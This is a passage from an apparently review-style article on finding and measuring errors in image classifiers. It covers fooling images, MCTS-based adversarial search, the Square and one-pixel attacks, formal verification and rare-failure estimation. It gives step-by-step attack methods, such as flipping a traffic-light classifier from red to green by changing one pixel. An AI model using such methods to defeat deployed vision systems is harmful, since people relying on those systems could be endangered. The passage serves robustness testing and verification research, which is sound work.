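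The search may also be partly responsible for the scribbles. Because the rollouts are random, nearly every drawing that the classifier scored during planning had a stray line added. This might greatly lower the classifier's confidence in a clean outline of an animal but would hardly change its confidence in a dense scribble, so the average scores could have favoured scribbles. The planner managed to draw digits despite the same problem, but drawing a 3 requires planning only a few strokes. Inception-v3 also needs far more computation per image than the digit classifiers, so the planner probably ran fewer simulations per step. Comparing random rollouts with more careful ones would show whether any of this mattered.

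There is very little published evidence for any of this. Akten and Grierson presented the project as work in progress at a NIPS workshop in December 2016, and their paper shows three drawings. They don't say how many runs they did, and they judged for themselves that the scribbles were unrecognisable. People might well do better than chance at matching the scribbles to labels on a short list, as they did with some of the evolved images, but that wouldn't show that they could recognise a meerkat. The collaborative side of the project was tested even less. Akten writes that, because of these results, they spent no more time on ways for a user to control the drawing and moved on to a different study.

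### Ink prints that score highly on many classifiers

The artist Tom White has shown that drawings can work with photograph classifiers, contrary to the strong version of the encoding explanation. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes a system that makes abstract ink prints of ImageNet classes such as a cello, a starfish and a hammerhead shark. The system varies the placement and thickness of the strokes and the colour of the ink. It uses random search and scores each drawing on several fixed classifiers. The prints are no more like photographs than a pen line is, but people can recognise at least some of them.

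White used six networks to make his print of a tick. He then tested a photograph of the physical print on those six and seven others, and they gave the "tick" label very high scores. One of the seven, InceptionResNetV2, responded more strongly to the print than to any of the 50 photographs of ticks in the ImageNet validation set. This transfer is impressive, but it is also a warning about the score, since the print is only a few strokes of ink.

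White tested recognition on 12 students who did not know the research. He showed them four pairs of prints, each pair made for one class, and asked them to choose among "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish". All 12 matched all four pairs correctly. Someone who guessed, using each label once, would do this only one time in 24, so luck is not a plausible explanation for 12 perfect scores. However, the four labels are very different, and Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement on the evolved images fell sharply when the wrong labels also suited the picture. The students' result is much stronger than any result for the evolved images, but White did not test his prints against wrong labels that also suited them.

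White's success does not show which change made the difference. Scoring on several networks probably helped, because a scribble that exploits the quirks of one network will often fail on another. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) offers some support for this. It found that small-perturbation examples that transfer between vision models also influence people who see them only briefly, so features that many networks share may overlap with features that people use. But scoring on several networks is not enough by itself, since Nguyen and colleagues evolved images that fooled three at once.

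The strokes may matter as much, because a print made from a few broad, coloured strokes cannot contain the dense texture that the drawing agent could build up over hundreds of moves. The search therefore has to find high scores among simple shapes. White also chose which drawings to print and show, and he doesn't say for how many classes the system produced nothing usable. Running his strokes against Inception-v3 alone, or the agent's pen against his six networks, would separate the effect of the strokes from that of the networks.

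White took the idea further with a set of more than a thousand pictures of human eyes, on which he trained his own classifiers. When he showed the resulting print to Google's commercial image service, whose training data he did not know, it suggested labels including "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". He calls this a "whiteboard attack", meaning an attack on a model that the attacker knows nothing about and that may not exist yet. The term is a little odd for this print, because it depicts an eye and the service arguably made no error.

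### Triangles scored by CLIP

In *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, Tian and Ha (2021) used CLIP as their only evaluator and still reported pictures that fit their captions. They represent each picture as a set of transparent triangles. Each triangle takes ten numbers, six for its corners and four for its colour and transparency, so a picture made of 50 triangles is a list of 500 numbers. The search tries random changes to this list, uses the resulting CLIP scores to estimate which direction improves the picture's score, and moves all the numbers in that direction.

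Tian and Ha changed the scoring in two ways that the drawing agent did not. First, they averaged the scores of several random crops of each picture to prevent overfitting, where a picture scores well only in one exact form. Cropping should guard against most images like the scattered dots that Gupta and colleagues found for CLIP. Second, they filled the background with fresh random noise so that a picture's score could not depend on the exact colour of the areas between the triangles. They also limited each triangle to 10% opacity, but only to stop triangles in front from hiding those behind.

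After 2,000 steps, the captions "Self" and "Human" produced something like a human figure, and "Walt Disney Land" produced shapes like castles. Four runs on the same caption produced four quite different pictures, the kind of variety Akten and Grierson had wanted. Tian and Ha describe the pictures as aligned with human interpretation, but they selected and judged the examples themselves, without asking other viewers. Anyone who reads the caption first will also find it easier to see a castle in a group of triangles.

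In more informative experiments with a second evaluator, they used the same triangles and search to copy a given picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*, and scored each attempt by its pixel-by-pixel difference from the original. More triangles always improved the score. Their search also beat an older evolutionary algorithm, scoring 99.62% against 97.23%, where 100% is a perfect copy. The older algorithm did not catch up even with 56 times as many further steps. Because the score measured closeness to a particular picture, a stronger search produced a better copy.

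With CLIP, more triangles did not always help. Increasing the number to 200 improved the picture for a caption about a corporate headquarters but gave a poor one for "a picture of Tokyo". Tian and Ha suspect that too many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange, in which case the search failed to raise the score. Alternatively, the search may have over-optimised, using the extra triangles to reach a higher CLIP score with a worse picture. Comparing the CLIP scores of the 50-triangle and 200-triangle pictures of Tokyo would show which happened, but Tian and Ha report only the pictures.

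### Agents that learn from people's drawings

Akten regards Sketch-RNN, a different kind of system that Google released in 2017, as the successor to his agent. It learned from people's sketches, recorded as sequences of pen strokes, and can continue a drawing that a user has begun, for example by adding the rest of a cat to a tail. The network proposes the strokes itself, so it does not search for whatever a photograph classifier scores highest. Akten and Grierson could not easily have used this approach in 2016, because no large public collection of labelled stroke drawings existed. Google had an internal collection of over 50 million drawings, which it published in 2017.

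Other collaborative agents still optimise towards a goal. Ibarrola, Lawton and Grace (2022), in *A Collaborative, Interactive and Context-Aware Drawing Agent for Co-Creative Design*, present one that develops a user's partial sketch by adding and changing lines. Researchers in this area do not always measure whether the drawings are recognisable. *AI Drawing Partner* (2025) analyses how the user and the agent interacted in ten five-minute sessions, which doesn't show whether an evaluator works. Fan, Ha and Dinculescu (2019), in *collabdraw*, came closer to the test that the 2016 agent lacked. They paired people with a recurrent network, which processes sequences, and found that the joint sketches were as recognisable as those that people drew by themselves.

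## Tree search for the smallest change that alters a label

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can also be used to find a classifier's mistakes on purpose. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) used MCTS to test image classifiers within a year of the drawing agent. Its search produces small-perturbation examples, rather than fooling images like the drawing agent's, and tries to make the change as small as possible.

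### Testing as a two-player game

There are too many possible changes to try them all, so Wicker and colleagues split each change into two choices and treat them as moves in a game. Player I picks a feature of the image, then player II picks a pixel in that feature and sets it to its highest or lowest value. They take turns until the label changes or the total change exceeds a limit d. In theory, player II can help player I, oppose it or choose at random. In the experiments player II helps, so the game is a single search with two kinds of move.

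The program finds features with the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), a computer vision algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and marks points that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each marked point, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how well the point persists from one level of blur to the next.

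The keypoints define a saliency distribution, which determines how often the search tries each pixel. Each keypoint contributes a bell curve centred on its position, with a width set by the keypoint's size and a weight set by its share of the total response strength. If an image had two keypoints with strengths 3 and 1, a rollout would pick the stronger one 75% of the time and then change a pixel that is probably near its centre. The drawing agent's rollouts were not guided in this way. Wicker and colleagues consider SIFT a reasonable proxy for what people notice, but a network may rely on other parts of the image. The tree search can correct for this because it learns from the rewards which keypoints matter, so a poor starting distribution only slows the search.

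The reward for a rollout is 1 divided by the distance between the changed image and the original. In the main experiments, this distance is the number of changed values, known as L0. On a greyscale image, a rollout that alters the label after changing two pixels gets 0.5, and one that needs ten pixels gets 0.1. A rollout that passes the distance limit d without altering the label gets slightly less than 1/d. The reward doesn't include the classifier's confidence. The search needs only the label, which it uses to tell when to end a rollout.

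### Digits, small photographs and traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues gave the search one minute for each of 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It altered the label by changing an average of 14.1 of the 784 pixels on MNIST and 9 of the 3,072 colour values on CIFAR-10. L0 ignores the size of each change, so the search can turn a black pixel white, and the changes are often visible.

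Wicker and colleagues compared these averages with published figures for two attacks that need the network's weights. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) needed between 17 and 25 changes, depending on the version and dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) needed 8.5 on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. They concede that CW beat their search, but this is clear only for MNIST, because the CIFAR-10 figure counts pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so 5.8 pixels could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 changed values.

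The most worrying results are for a network that classifies dashboard camera images as showing a red traffic light, a green one or none. It won a contest run by the company Nexar, with over 90% accuracy. Wicker and colleagues' search altered its labels by changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 values in an image, and took about 0.3 seconds per image. Each move changes all three colour values of one pixel, so this is probably about two pixels. They then searched for changes that would make the network label an image green, and succeeded on all 500 images that it did not already label green, with an average of 3.23 changed values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light green with 90% confidence.

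Larger images took more changes. The published examples for VGG16, an ImageNet network, needed between 113 and 287 pixel changes. Wicker and colleagues also printed an altered picture of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The object detector YOLO continued to label the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. They did this to answer a claim that camera movement makes adversarial examples harmless. One printed picture is enough to refute the general claim, but it is little evidence of how often such pictures still fool a detector when the camera moves.

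### Searching for errors and searching for high scores

The traffic light search and the drawing agent use the same algorithm, but finding a blind spot in the classifier is a failure for the drawing agent, which uses the classifier to plan. The traffic light search is a test, so it succeeds if it finds that changing one pixel changes the label from red to green.

The tester's reward depends only on the usual assumption that a small change leaves the true class the same, not on the classifier being right. That assumption can fail, since a few dozen white pixels could complete a stroke and turn one digit into another. But the search is rewarded for making the change smaller, which makes the assumption safer. A search for high confidence can instead move ever further from the images on which the classifier is reliable. More computing therefore helps a tester fairly dependably, but it may give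 a planner a higher score for a worse drawing.

In testing, a failed search proves very little, because MCTS is certain to find the smallest change only once it has explored the whole game tree. Wicker and colleagues estimate the tree's size at roughly 1000^20 for small images and 50000^100 for ImageNet. In practice, their program stops after a set number of iterations, such as 10 or 20, without improvement.

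### Bounds on the maximum safe radius

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) extended the game to also show that a label is safe. It defines the maximum safe radius of an image as the distance to the nearest image with a different label (or with one particular wrong label). No change smaller than this radius can alter the label.

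Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius. If the search finds one at a distance of 3, the radius is at most 3. The program DeepGame uses MCTS to look for these examples and stores the closest one found so far at every node of the tree, so the bound never gets looser.

A lower bound on the smallest change requires a proof that no smaller change alters the label. DeepGame looks for this proof with A*, an algorithm for finding shortest routes. Here a route is a series of pixel changes, and the destination is any image with a different label. A* always expands the option with the lowest sum of the distance covered so far and the estimated distance remaining. It can guarantee the shortest route only if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance. To keep its estimate admissible, DeepGame needs a distance within which the label is guaranteed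 not to change.

### The Lipschitz argument

That distance comes from a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than K·r. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a confidence of 0.65 for "4" and 0.25 for "9", its second choice. The margin is 0.4. If each confidence can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the worst case is that one falls while the other rises, so the margin shrinks by at most 2 per unit. After a change of size r, the margin is at least

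0.4 − 2r

This is positive whenever r is below 0.2, so no change smaller than 0.2 can make "9" overtake "4". If the same limit applies to the other classes, they can't overtake "4" either, because they start further behind. In general, the guaranteed distance is the margin divided by the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a theorem of this kind for classifiers with any number of classes.

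The argument guarantees that the label is stable, even if the label is wrong. Inception-v3 labeled the drawing agent's scribble "meerkat" with 99.999% confidence, a margin of almost 1 over any other label. If that margin could shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, the same calculation would certify the "meerkat" label for every image within a distance of just under 0.5 from the scribble.

To cover a larger region, Wu and colleagues lay a grid of images over it, with neighbouring values a step τ apart. Each grid image has its own guaranteed distance. If these distances are large enough to cover the gaps between grid images, and every grid image has the right label, then every image in the region has the right label too.

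The guarantee needs a valid Lipschitz constant, which Wu and colleagues assume is available. Image networks always have one, but a loose estimate gives a small guaranteed distance, and methods for finding a tight estimate generally need the network's weights. Using the search to guarantee a distance therefore makes it less of a black-box method. The proof also doesn't apply to L0, the distance used in the traffic light results.

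The condition also depends on the margins at the grid images. Where the label changes, two classes tie and the margin is zero, so some grid image near the tie will have a guaranteed distance too short to cover the gap. The condition therefore holds only in regions where the label never changes, except in borderline cases. It can prove a region safe, but Wu and colleagues also use it to bound the error in their estimate of the maximum safe radius when an adversarial example exists, and it seems too demanding for that.

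The main obstacle is the number of grid images. For a picture of 784 pixels, the farthest point in a grid cell is 14τ from the nearest corner in straight-line (L2) distance. If the guaranteed distance is 0.2 at every grid image, τ can be at most 1/70. At that step size, keeping each pixel the same or moving it by one step gives 2^784 images, about 10^236, all within 0.4 of the original. The work grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and A* can skip only some of it.

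For one MNIST image of a 4, MCTS found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, about the same as turning eight pixels from black to white. A* proved that no change up to a distance of 0.012 alters the label, which is about the same as changing one pixel by three of 255 grey levels. The smallest change that alters the label could be anywhere between these two bounds. Early iterations of A* took minutes, and later ones sometimes took hours. When Wu and colleagues fixed the number of iterations and let the search change more of the image, the gap between the bounds widened.

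Wu and colleagues also tested classifiers of German traffic signs. In one example, a change of 0.88 turned "go right or straight" into "go left or straight". In a competitive version of the game, player I picks the features that are hardest to exploit. For a "speed limit 70" sign, MCTS found no change to at least one feature that altered the label, and they call that feature robust. Showing that it is robust would require a complete search of the feature or a proof.

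### How far the distance comparisons can be trusted

Wu and colleagues also compared DeepGame with other tools on 1,000 images per dataset, with a limit of ten minutes. For this test, they replaced MCTS with a version of A* whose estimate is deliberately too high. This version finds adversarial examples faster but loses the guarantee. The table shows the average number of changes reported in both papers. The 2018 figures for CIFAR-10 count pixels, while the 2017 ones count colour values, except for CW.

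| Method | MNIST, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 2017 | MNIST, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS game of Wicker and colleagues | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| DeepGame with inadmissible A* | – | – | 6.11 | 2.86 |
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | 17–20 | 20–25 | 33.86 | 19.61 |

The MCTS game needed about twice as many changes on MNIST in 2018 as in 2017, although it had a longer time limit and all three of its creators worked on both papers. It ran for only 12 seconds per image on average, so it seems to have stopped long before the limit. Differences in networks and settings may explain the rest of the gap. A small average number of changes shows that a network is fragile, but a large one may only mean that the search stopped early. The best MNIST result in the 2018 table came from A*, so the table is not evidence for tree search.

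### What verification tools can certify in 2025 and 2026

Most current verifiers work from the network's weights. They take a region of images and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain each neuron's output. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final ranges, no image in the region changes the label. If not, the ranges may be too wide, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and tries again, a method called branch and bound. Verifiers often split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Splitting on 20 neurons can produce about a million cases, which is why large networks remain difficult to verify.

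*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses MCTS to search a tree whose nodes are the cases the verifier splits the problem into, favouring those that look most likely to contain a real counterexample. This can expose an unsafe label sooner, but it helps less when the label is safe, because a proof has to cover every case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) argues that an MCTS verifier follows a fixed policy and does poorly when its guide to counterexamples is wrong. It proposes a more random search that can take a different path on each run.

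An annual competition compares the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 25 sets of problems. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines range calculations with branch and bound. It won again in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 problems included networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a VGG16 and a vision transformer, so the tools can at least attempt the kinds of networks that people use on photographs. But a typical problem covers one image and one small radius, with a time limit of minutes. The scoring is also relative, so the best tool on each set receives 100 however many problems it solved. Both reports still call neural network verification an open problem.

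Even a finished proof may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because verifiers often reason about exact numbers while computers round them. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that very slightly exceeded the problem's limits, so one tool could prove a label safe while another received credit for a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026 but concede that the result in very close cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

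The alternative is to train a network that is easy to certify. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but this bound can be much too high. For example, ten layers that each at most double distances give a bound of 1,024. If the whole network at most doubles them, the certified radius is 512 times smaller than it could be. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid much of this loss by building the network from operations that preserve distances or at least never increase them. They trained ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters, where most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a proof that no change within the radius alters the label. At a radius of 1, they report certified accuracy up to 8% better than that of earlier Lipschitz models.

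The certified radii are still small. A network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) labels 81.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. The larger change, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, would move each by about two levels out of 255. Other methods in the same comparison certify about 35% of images against changes of up to 8/255 in every value at once, but their networks label only about half of the unchanged images correctly.

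None of these certificates would have protected the drawing agent, because its scribbles were far from any photograph with a known label. Verifiers can also check other properties, such as whether any image in a large region gets a high score for "meerkat". But a region large enough to contain the agent's scribbles would probably also contain good drawings of meerkats, and a verifier needs a numerical description that separates the scribbles from the good drawings.

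## Random sampling and guided search compared

Counting a classifier's errors on many random inputs takes much less computation than trying to prove, with a verifier, that a small region contains none. Random testing measures how common errors are, but not how easily a search can find one, so a low error count doesn't show that errors are hard to find.

An error rate is the share of inputs from some stated distribution that the classifier gets wrong. If the rate is p, the chance that N independent samples include at least one error is

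1 − (1 − p)^N

If a classifier's error rate is 2%, about 150 random samples give a 95% chance of seeing an error, but if the rate is one in a billion, it takes about three billion samples. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a one-in-a-billion failure, so such a system is very hard to tell apart from one that never fails. If N random samples contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/N.

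### A million transformed digits

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, used random sampling on handwritten digits. They generated a million digits with InfiMNIST, a program that slightly shifts, rotates or stretches MNIST digits and adds noise, and tested them on three LeNet networks. About 2.2% were adversarial.

Rozsa and colleagues call this proportion very small and warn that guessing and checking can take too much computation to be practical. Whether it does depends on how many errors someone needs. Finding one takes 45 guesses on average, which is very little computation for a network as small as LeNet. But Rozsa and colleagues wanted a large and varied supply of errors to use as training data, and they note that a good classifier gets the vast majority of randomly altered images right. Some of the 2.2% may also be ordinary mistakes,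 since the LeNet that Nguyen and colleagues attacked got 0.94% of unaltered new digits wrong.

The 2.2% rate depends on the sampler as much as on the networks. InfiMNIST only makes images that look like digits, so it would never produce the static that LeNet labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, and the rate does not measure how common images like that are.

Random sampling is also a useful check on other attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each image, within the same size limit as the attack. An attack that uses the network's weights should succeed more often than noise. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack, and the classifier may be no safer than before. They also say that black-box attacks should almost always do worse than attacks that use gradients. If black-box attacks do better, that is strong evidence of gradient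 masking, where the errors remain but the gradients no longer lead to them.

### How feedback changes the odds

Suppose an image has 20 patches, each light or dark, and the classifier misclassifies only one of the possible combinations. A random image has about a one in a million chance of matching it. But if each patch that matches that combination slightly raises the score of the wrong class, a search can start from any image, flip one patch at a time and keep the flips that raise the score, and so find the error in at most 21 queries.

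With 100 patches, the error rate falls to about one in 10^30, so nobody would ever find the error by sampling. The search needs at most 101 queries. However, if the score stayed flat until every patch was correct, the search would do no better than guessing. The advantage of a guided search depends on the score improving along the way. (The tree search of Wicker and colleagues saw only labels, so it used the size of the change as its feedback.)

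### The Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, turned this idea into a fast black-box attack. They call the method random search but distinguish it from random sampling, because each step builds on the best image so far. The attack may change every colour value in a photograph by up to ε. In their main tests ε is 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 levels out of 255. The attack works as follows:

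1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
3. For each of the three colours, choose at random whether the whole square is ε above or ε below the original photograph.
4. Run the classifier and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Keep the new square if the margin fell, and otherwise restore the old values.
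5. Repeat from step 2 until another class wins or the queries run out.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In an image 224 pixels wide, they start at about 50 pixels across and end at 3, so the search makes coarse changes before fine ones.

Changing square patches of pixels works well against convolutional networks because their first layer slides small square filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when every pixel under it changes. If the filter is 3 by 3 and the attack changes 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square fully covers 16 filter positions. A 3-by-12 strip fully covers 10, and a 2-by-18 strip fully covers none.

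In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack against undefended networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 10,000 queries per photograph. The query counts cover only successful attacks.

| Network | Attack failed | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

SignHunter, the earlier attack with the lowest mean query count, needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries. But feedback doesn't explain all of the attack's efficiency. A median of 1 query for VGG16 means that the random stripes alone changed the label of at least half the photographs. The stripes were plain sampling, from a distribution chosen by people who had noticed that convolutional networks are sensitive to stripes. The squares also matter. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels independently instead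 of squares raised the mean from 73 queries to 401, although the attack still never failed. All the versions in this comparison used feedback, so it doesn't show how well sampling alone would have done.

Mean query counts can mislead when attacks fail at different rates. With a limit on L2 distance instead, the Square Attack needed an average of 1,100 queries against Inception-v3, while another attack, SimBA, needed 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the photographs and the Square Attack on 7.1%, so the Square Attack's average included harder cases. On photographs where all three attacks in the comparison succeeded, the Square Attack needed 352 queries and SimBA 647.

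The Square Attack also exposed a case of gradient masking, in which a gradient attack made a classifier look much more robust than it was. At an L2 distance of 2.5, a digit classifier trained to resist small changes kept 36.0% accuracy against a gradient attack with 100 restarts, but only 2.4% against a single run of the Square Attack.

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes a search that can change only one pixel, but can make it any colour. Each candidate is therefore five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour.

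The search uses differential evolution, which mutates candidates using the differences between them. It starts with 400 random candidates. To make a new one, the usual formula takes one candidate and adds half the difference between two others. If their red values are 100, 200 and 120, the new red value is 100 + 0.5 × (200 − 120) = 140. The steps are large while the candidates are spread out and shrink as the candidates gather around a good pixel. The search compares each new candidate only with the one it would replace and keeps whichever produces higher confidence in the target class. This helps keep the population varied. The search runs for at most 100 generations and, in the main tests, stops early if confidence in the target class passes 50%.

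Su and colleagues attacked three networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels square. In the main tests, they ran a separate search for each of an image's nine wrong classes and counted the network as fooled if any search succeeded.

| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random pixels, Kaggle images | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
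| Differential evolution, original images | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Mean evaluations, Kaggle images | 16,000 | 12,400 | 20,000 |

The success rates in the last row, for the original images, are the most reliable. The Kaggle version of the dataset contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images, and the attack on it included images the networks already misclassified. On the original dataset, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, and the success rates fell by about half or more. They also fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 ImageNet photographs, where one pixel is a far smaller part of the picture. These networks are old, and the rates may not hold for newer ones.

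The comparison with random pixels is more relevant here because both methods make the same kind of change. However, it isn't clear how many tries the random method had. Su and colleagues describe 100 random changes per image, but also say that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. A hundred changes would reach fewer than a tenth of an image's 1,024 pixels, whereas 80,000 would reach each pixel about 78 times on average. If the random method had only 100 tries, much of the gap could come from the guided search having more.

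On either reading, random changes fooled two of the networks on more than 40% of the Kaggle images, so pixels that change the label must be fairly common in those images. Random changes fooled VGG16 on only 15.57% of the images, but differential evolution fooled it on 63.53%. Random testing alone would have greatly exaggerated VGG16's advantage over the other networks.

### Estimating very rare failures with multilevel splitting

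Feedback can also help to measure how rare an error is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, did this with multilevel splitting, a technique that dates from 1951. They give each input a score s, which for a classifier is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. An error occurs when s reaches 0. If that almost never happens, plain sampling returns nothing but zeros. Splitting instead measures a series of more common events:

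1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the chosen distribution, for example all changes of up to ε to one photograph.
2. Find the score that the top tenth reach. This becomes the first level.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move every copy at random many times, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. This spreads the copies over the whole region above the level.
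5. Find the score that the top tenth of these inputs reach, and repeat until the level gets to 0.

The failure rate is the product of the fractions of inputs that pass each stage. If there are ten stages and a tenth of the inputs pass each one, the rate is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Step 4 separates this method from a search for errors. A hill climb rejects every move that lowers the score, so the inputs it visits soon can't be used to estimate how much of the input space lies above a given score. Splitting accepts a move that lowers the score as long as the score stays above the current level. The copies therefore remain approximately a fair sample of the inputs above that level, and the fractions can be multiplied.

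Webb and colleagues used 1,000 moves per copy in their first experiment. With that setting, ten stages take about 90 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need ten billion runs to produce one error on average at that error rate, and about a trillion to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%.

That experiment used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of the 500 properties to be checked could be violated. Plain sampling found no violation for 8 of these 172, even with ten billion samples. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Both methods correctly gave a violation rate of zero for the other 328 properties.

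Splitting agreed with plain sampling on image classifiers wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work, including on a network with about two million parameters. However, each estimate covered changes to a single image. Splitting needed more random moves for inputs with more dimensions. With too few moves, the copies stay too close to their parents, which can bias the estimate.

When no errors exist, the levels never reach 0, so the method needs a stopping rule. In one experiment on digits, Webb and colleagues treated any rate below e^−250, or about 10^−109, as zero. That cut-off is sensible for errors that arise by chance, but they warn that their measure may be unsuitable when there is an effective adversary, who may care only about the closest error. Such an error could lie in a region too small for the method to detect, or even in one with a probability of exactly zero.

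### Why a search's own queries give a poor failure rate

A failure rate is hard to estimate from the inputs a search has already tried, because each input depends on the ones before it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, mainly in software testing but also on four CIFAR-10 classifiers. They compared uniform sampling with three random walks. Each walk repeatedly altered the current image by small, medium or large mutations, keeping every pixel value within 16 levels (out of 255) of the original.

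The experiment used 600 images per classifier and ran each method ten times for 5,000 steps. It compared the share of steps that fooled the classifier with a reference rate from separate uniform samples. These reference rates were between 0.144 and 0.176. The relaxation time in the table is roughly the number of steps after which a walk's position no longer depends on where it was.

| Method | Relaxation time | Gap from the reference rate |
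|---|---|---|
| Small mutations | 45–56 | 0.141–0.186 |
| Medium mutations | About 10 | 0.100–0.156 |
| Large mutations | About 3 | 0.178–0.238 |
| Uniform sampling | About 1 | 0.064–0.122 |

Uniform sampling had the smallest gap on all four classifiers, as Xu and colleagues had predicted from its short relaxation time. Their reasoning is sound, because neighbouring steps in a walk test nearly the same image. With a relaxation time of 50, a walk of 5,000 steps can provide as little information as about 50 independent samples.

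The measured gaps support it only weakly, though, because their standard errors are around 0.1, as large as the differences between methods. Large mutations also had the biggest gap on every classifier, although their relaxation time was much shorter than that of small or medium mutations. Even the result for uniform sampling is odd, because its estimate and the reference rate each came from more than a million uniform samples and should agree far more closely if they cover the same images.

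None of the three walks was a guided search, because none used the classifier's output to decide what to keep. Xu and colleagues also do not claim that uniform sampling is generally the best way to optimise. Their experiment therefore shows at most that dependence between steps makes a measured error rate less reliable. Guided search also selects which images to keep, and this adds a bias that a longer run may not remove. The Square Attack typically fooled ResNet-50 by its eleventh query, but this doesn't mean that one in eleven random changes would fool it. A search that continued after its first success would probably stay near that error and make errors look even more common. Splitting avoids this bias by recording how much it discards at each stage.

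A low error rate under random sampling also doesn't show that a search will fail to find errors. The sampled rate is the right measure for sensor noise, dust or anything else that doesn't respond to the classifier's output. A search does respond to it, and can quickly find an error that sampling would never reveal, as in the example of the 100 patches. A proof that the region contains no errors would be better evidence. Without a proof, the next best evidence would be that several different searches had failed, each with plenty of queries and each shown to work on other classifiers.

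## Why these blind spots exist

Searches find confident errors even in classifiers that almost never fail on randomly chosen pictures. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen explanations, most of them for errors caused by small changes to a picture. A theory of fooling images has to explain both why the classifier chooses a class the picture doesn't show and why it is nearly certain of that choice.

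### Classes own more space than their examples fill

Nguyen and colleagues trace their fooling images to how classifiers learn. An image classifier is a discriminative model, meaning it learns the probability of each label given an image, but not how likely the image is. Training only has to place boundaries between the examples of different classes. These boundaries also divide the rest of image space, so every possible image falls in some class's region, however little it resembles the training set.

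Suppose two measurements, each from 0 to 100, describe every animal. All the cats fall within one square 10 units wide and all the dogs within another. A boundary between them might give each class half of the space, 50 times the area of its square. With ten measurements, each half would have five billion times the volume its examples occupy, and a photograph has over a hundred thousand measurements. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) similarly attributes unrecognisable images with high scores to the very small volume that real image classes occupy.

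This explains the label well but not the confidence. A classifier could divide the space in the same way and still give every strange image nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Nguyen and colleagues mention that they might have got low confidence across all classes. They suggest that fooling images get high confidence because they lie deep inside a class's region. This explanation holds only if confidence keeps rising with distance from the region's boundary, which depends on the kind of model.

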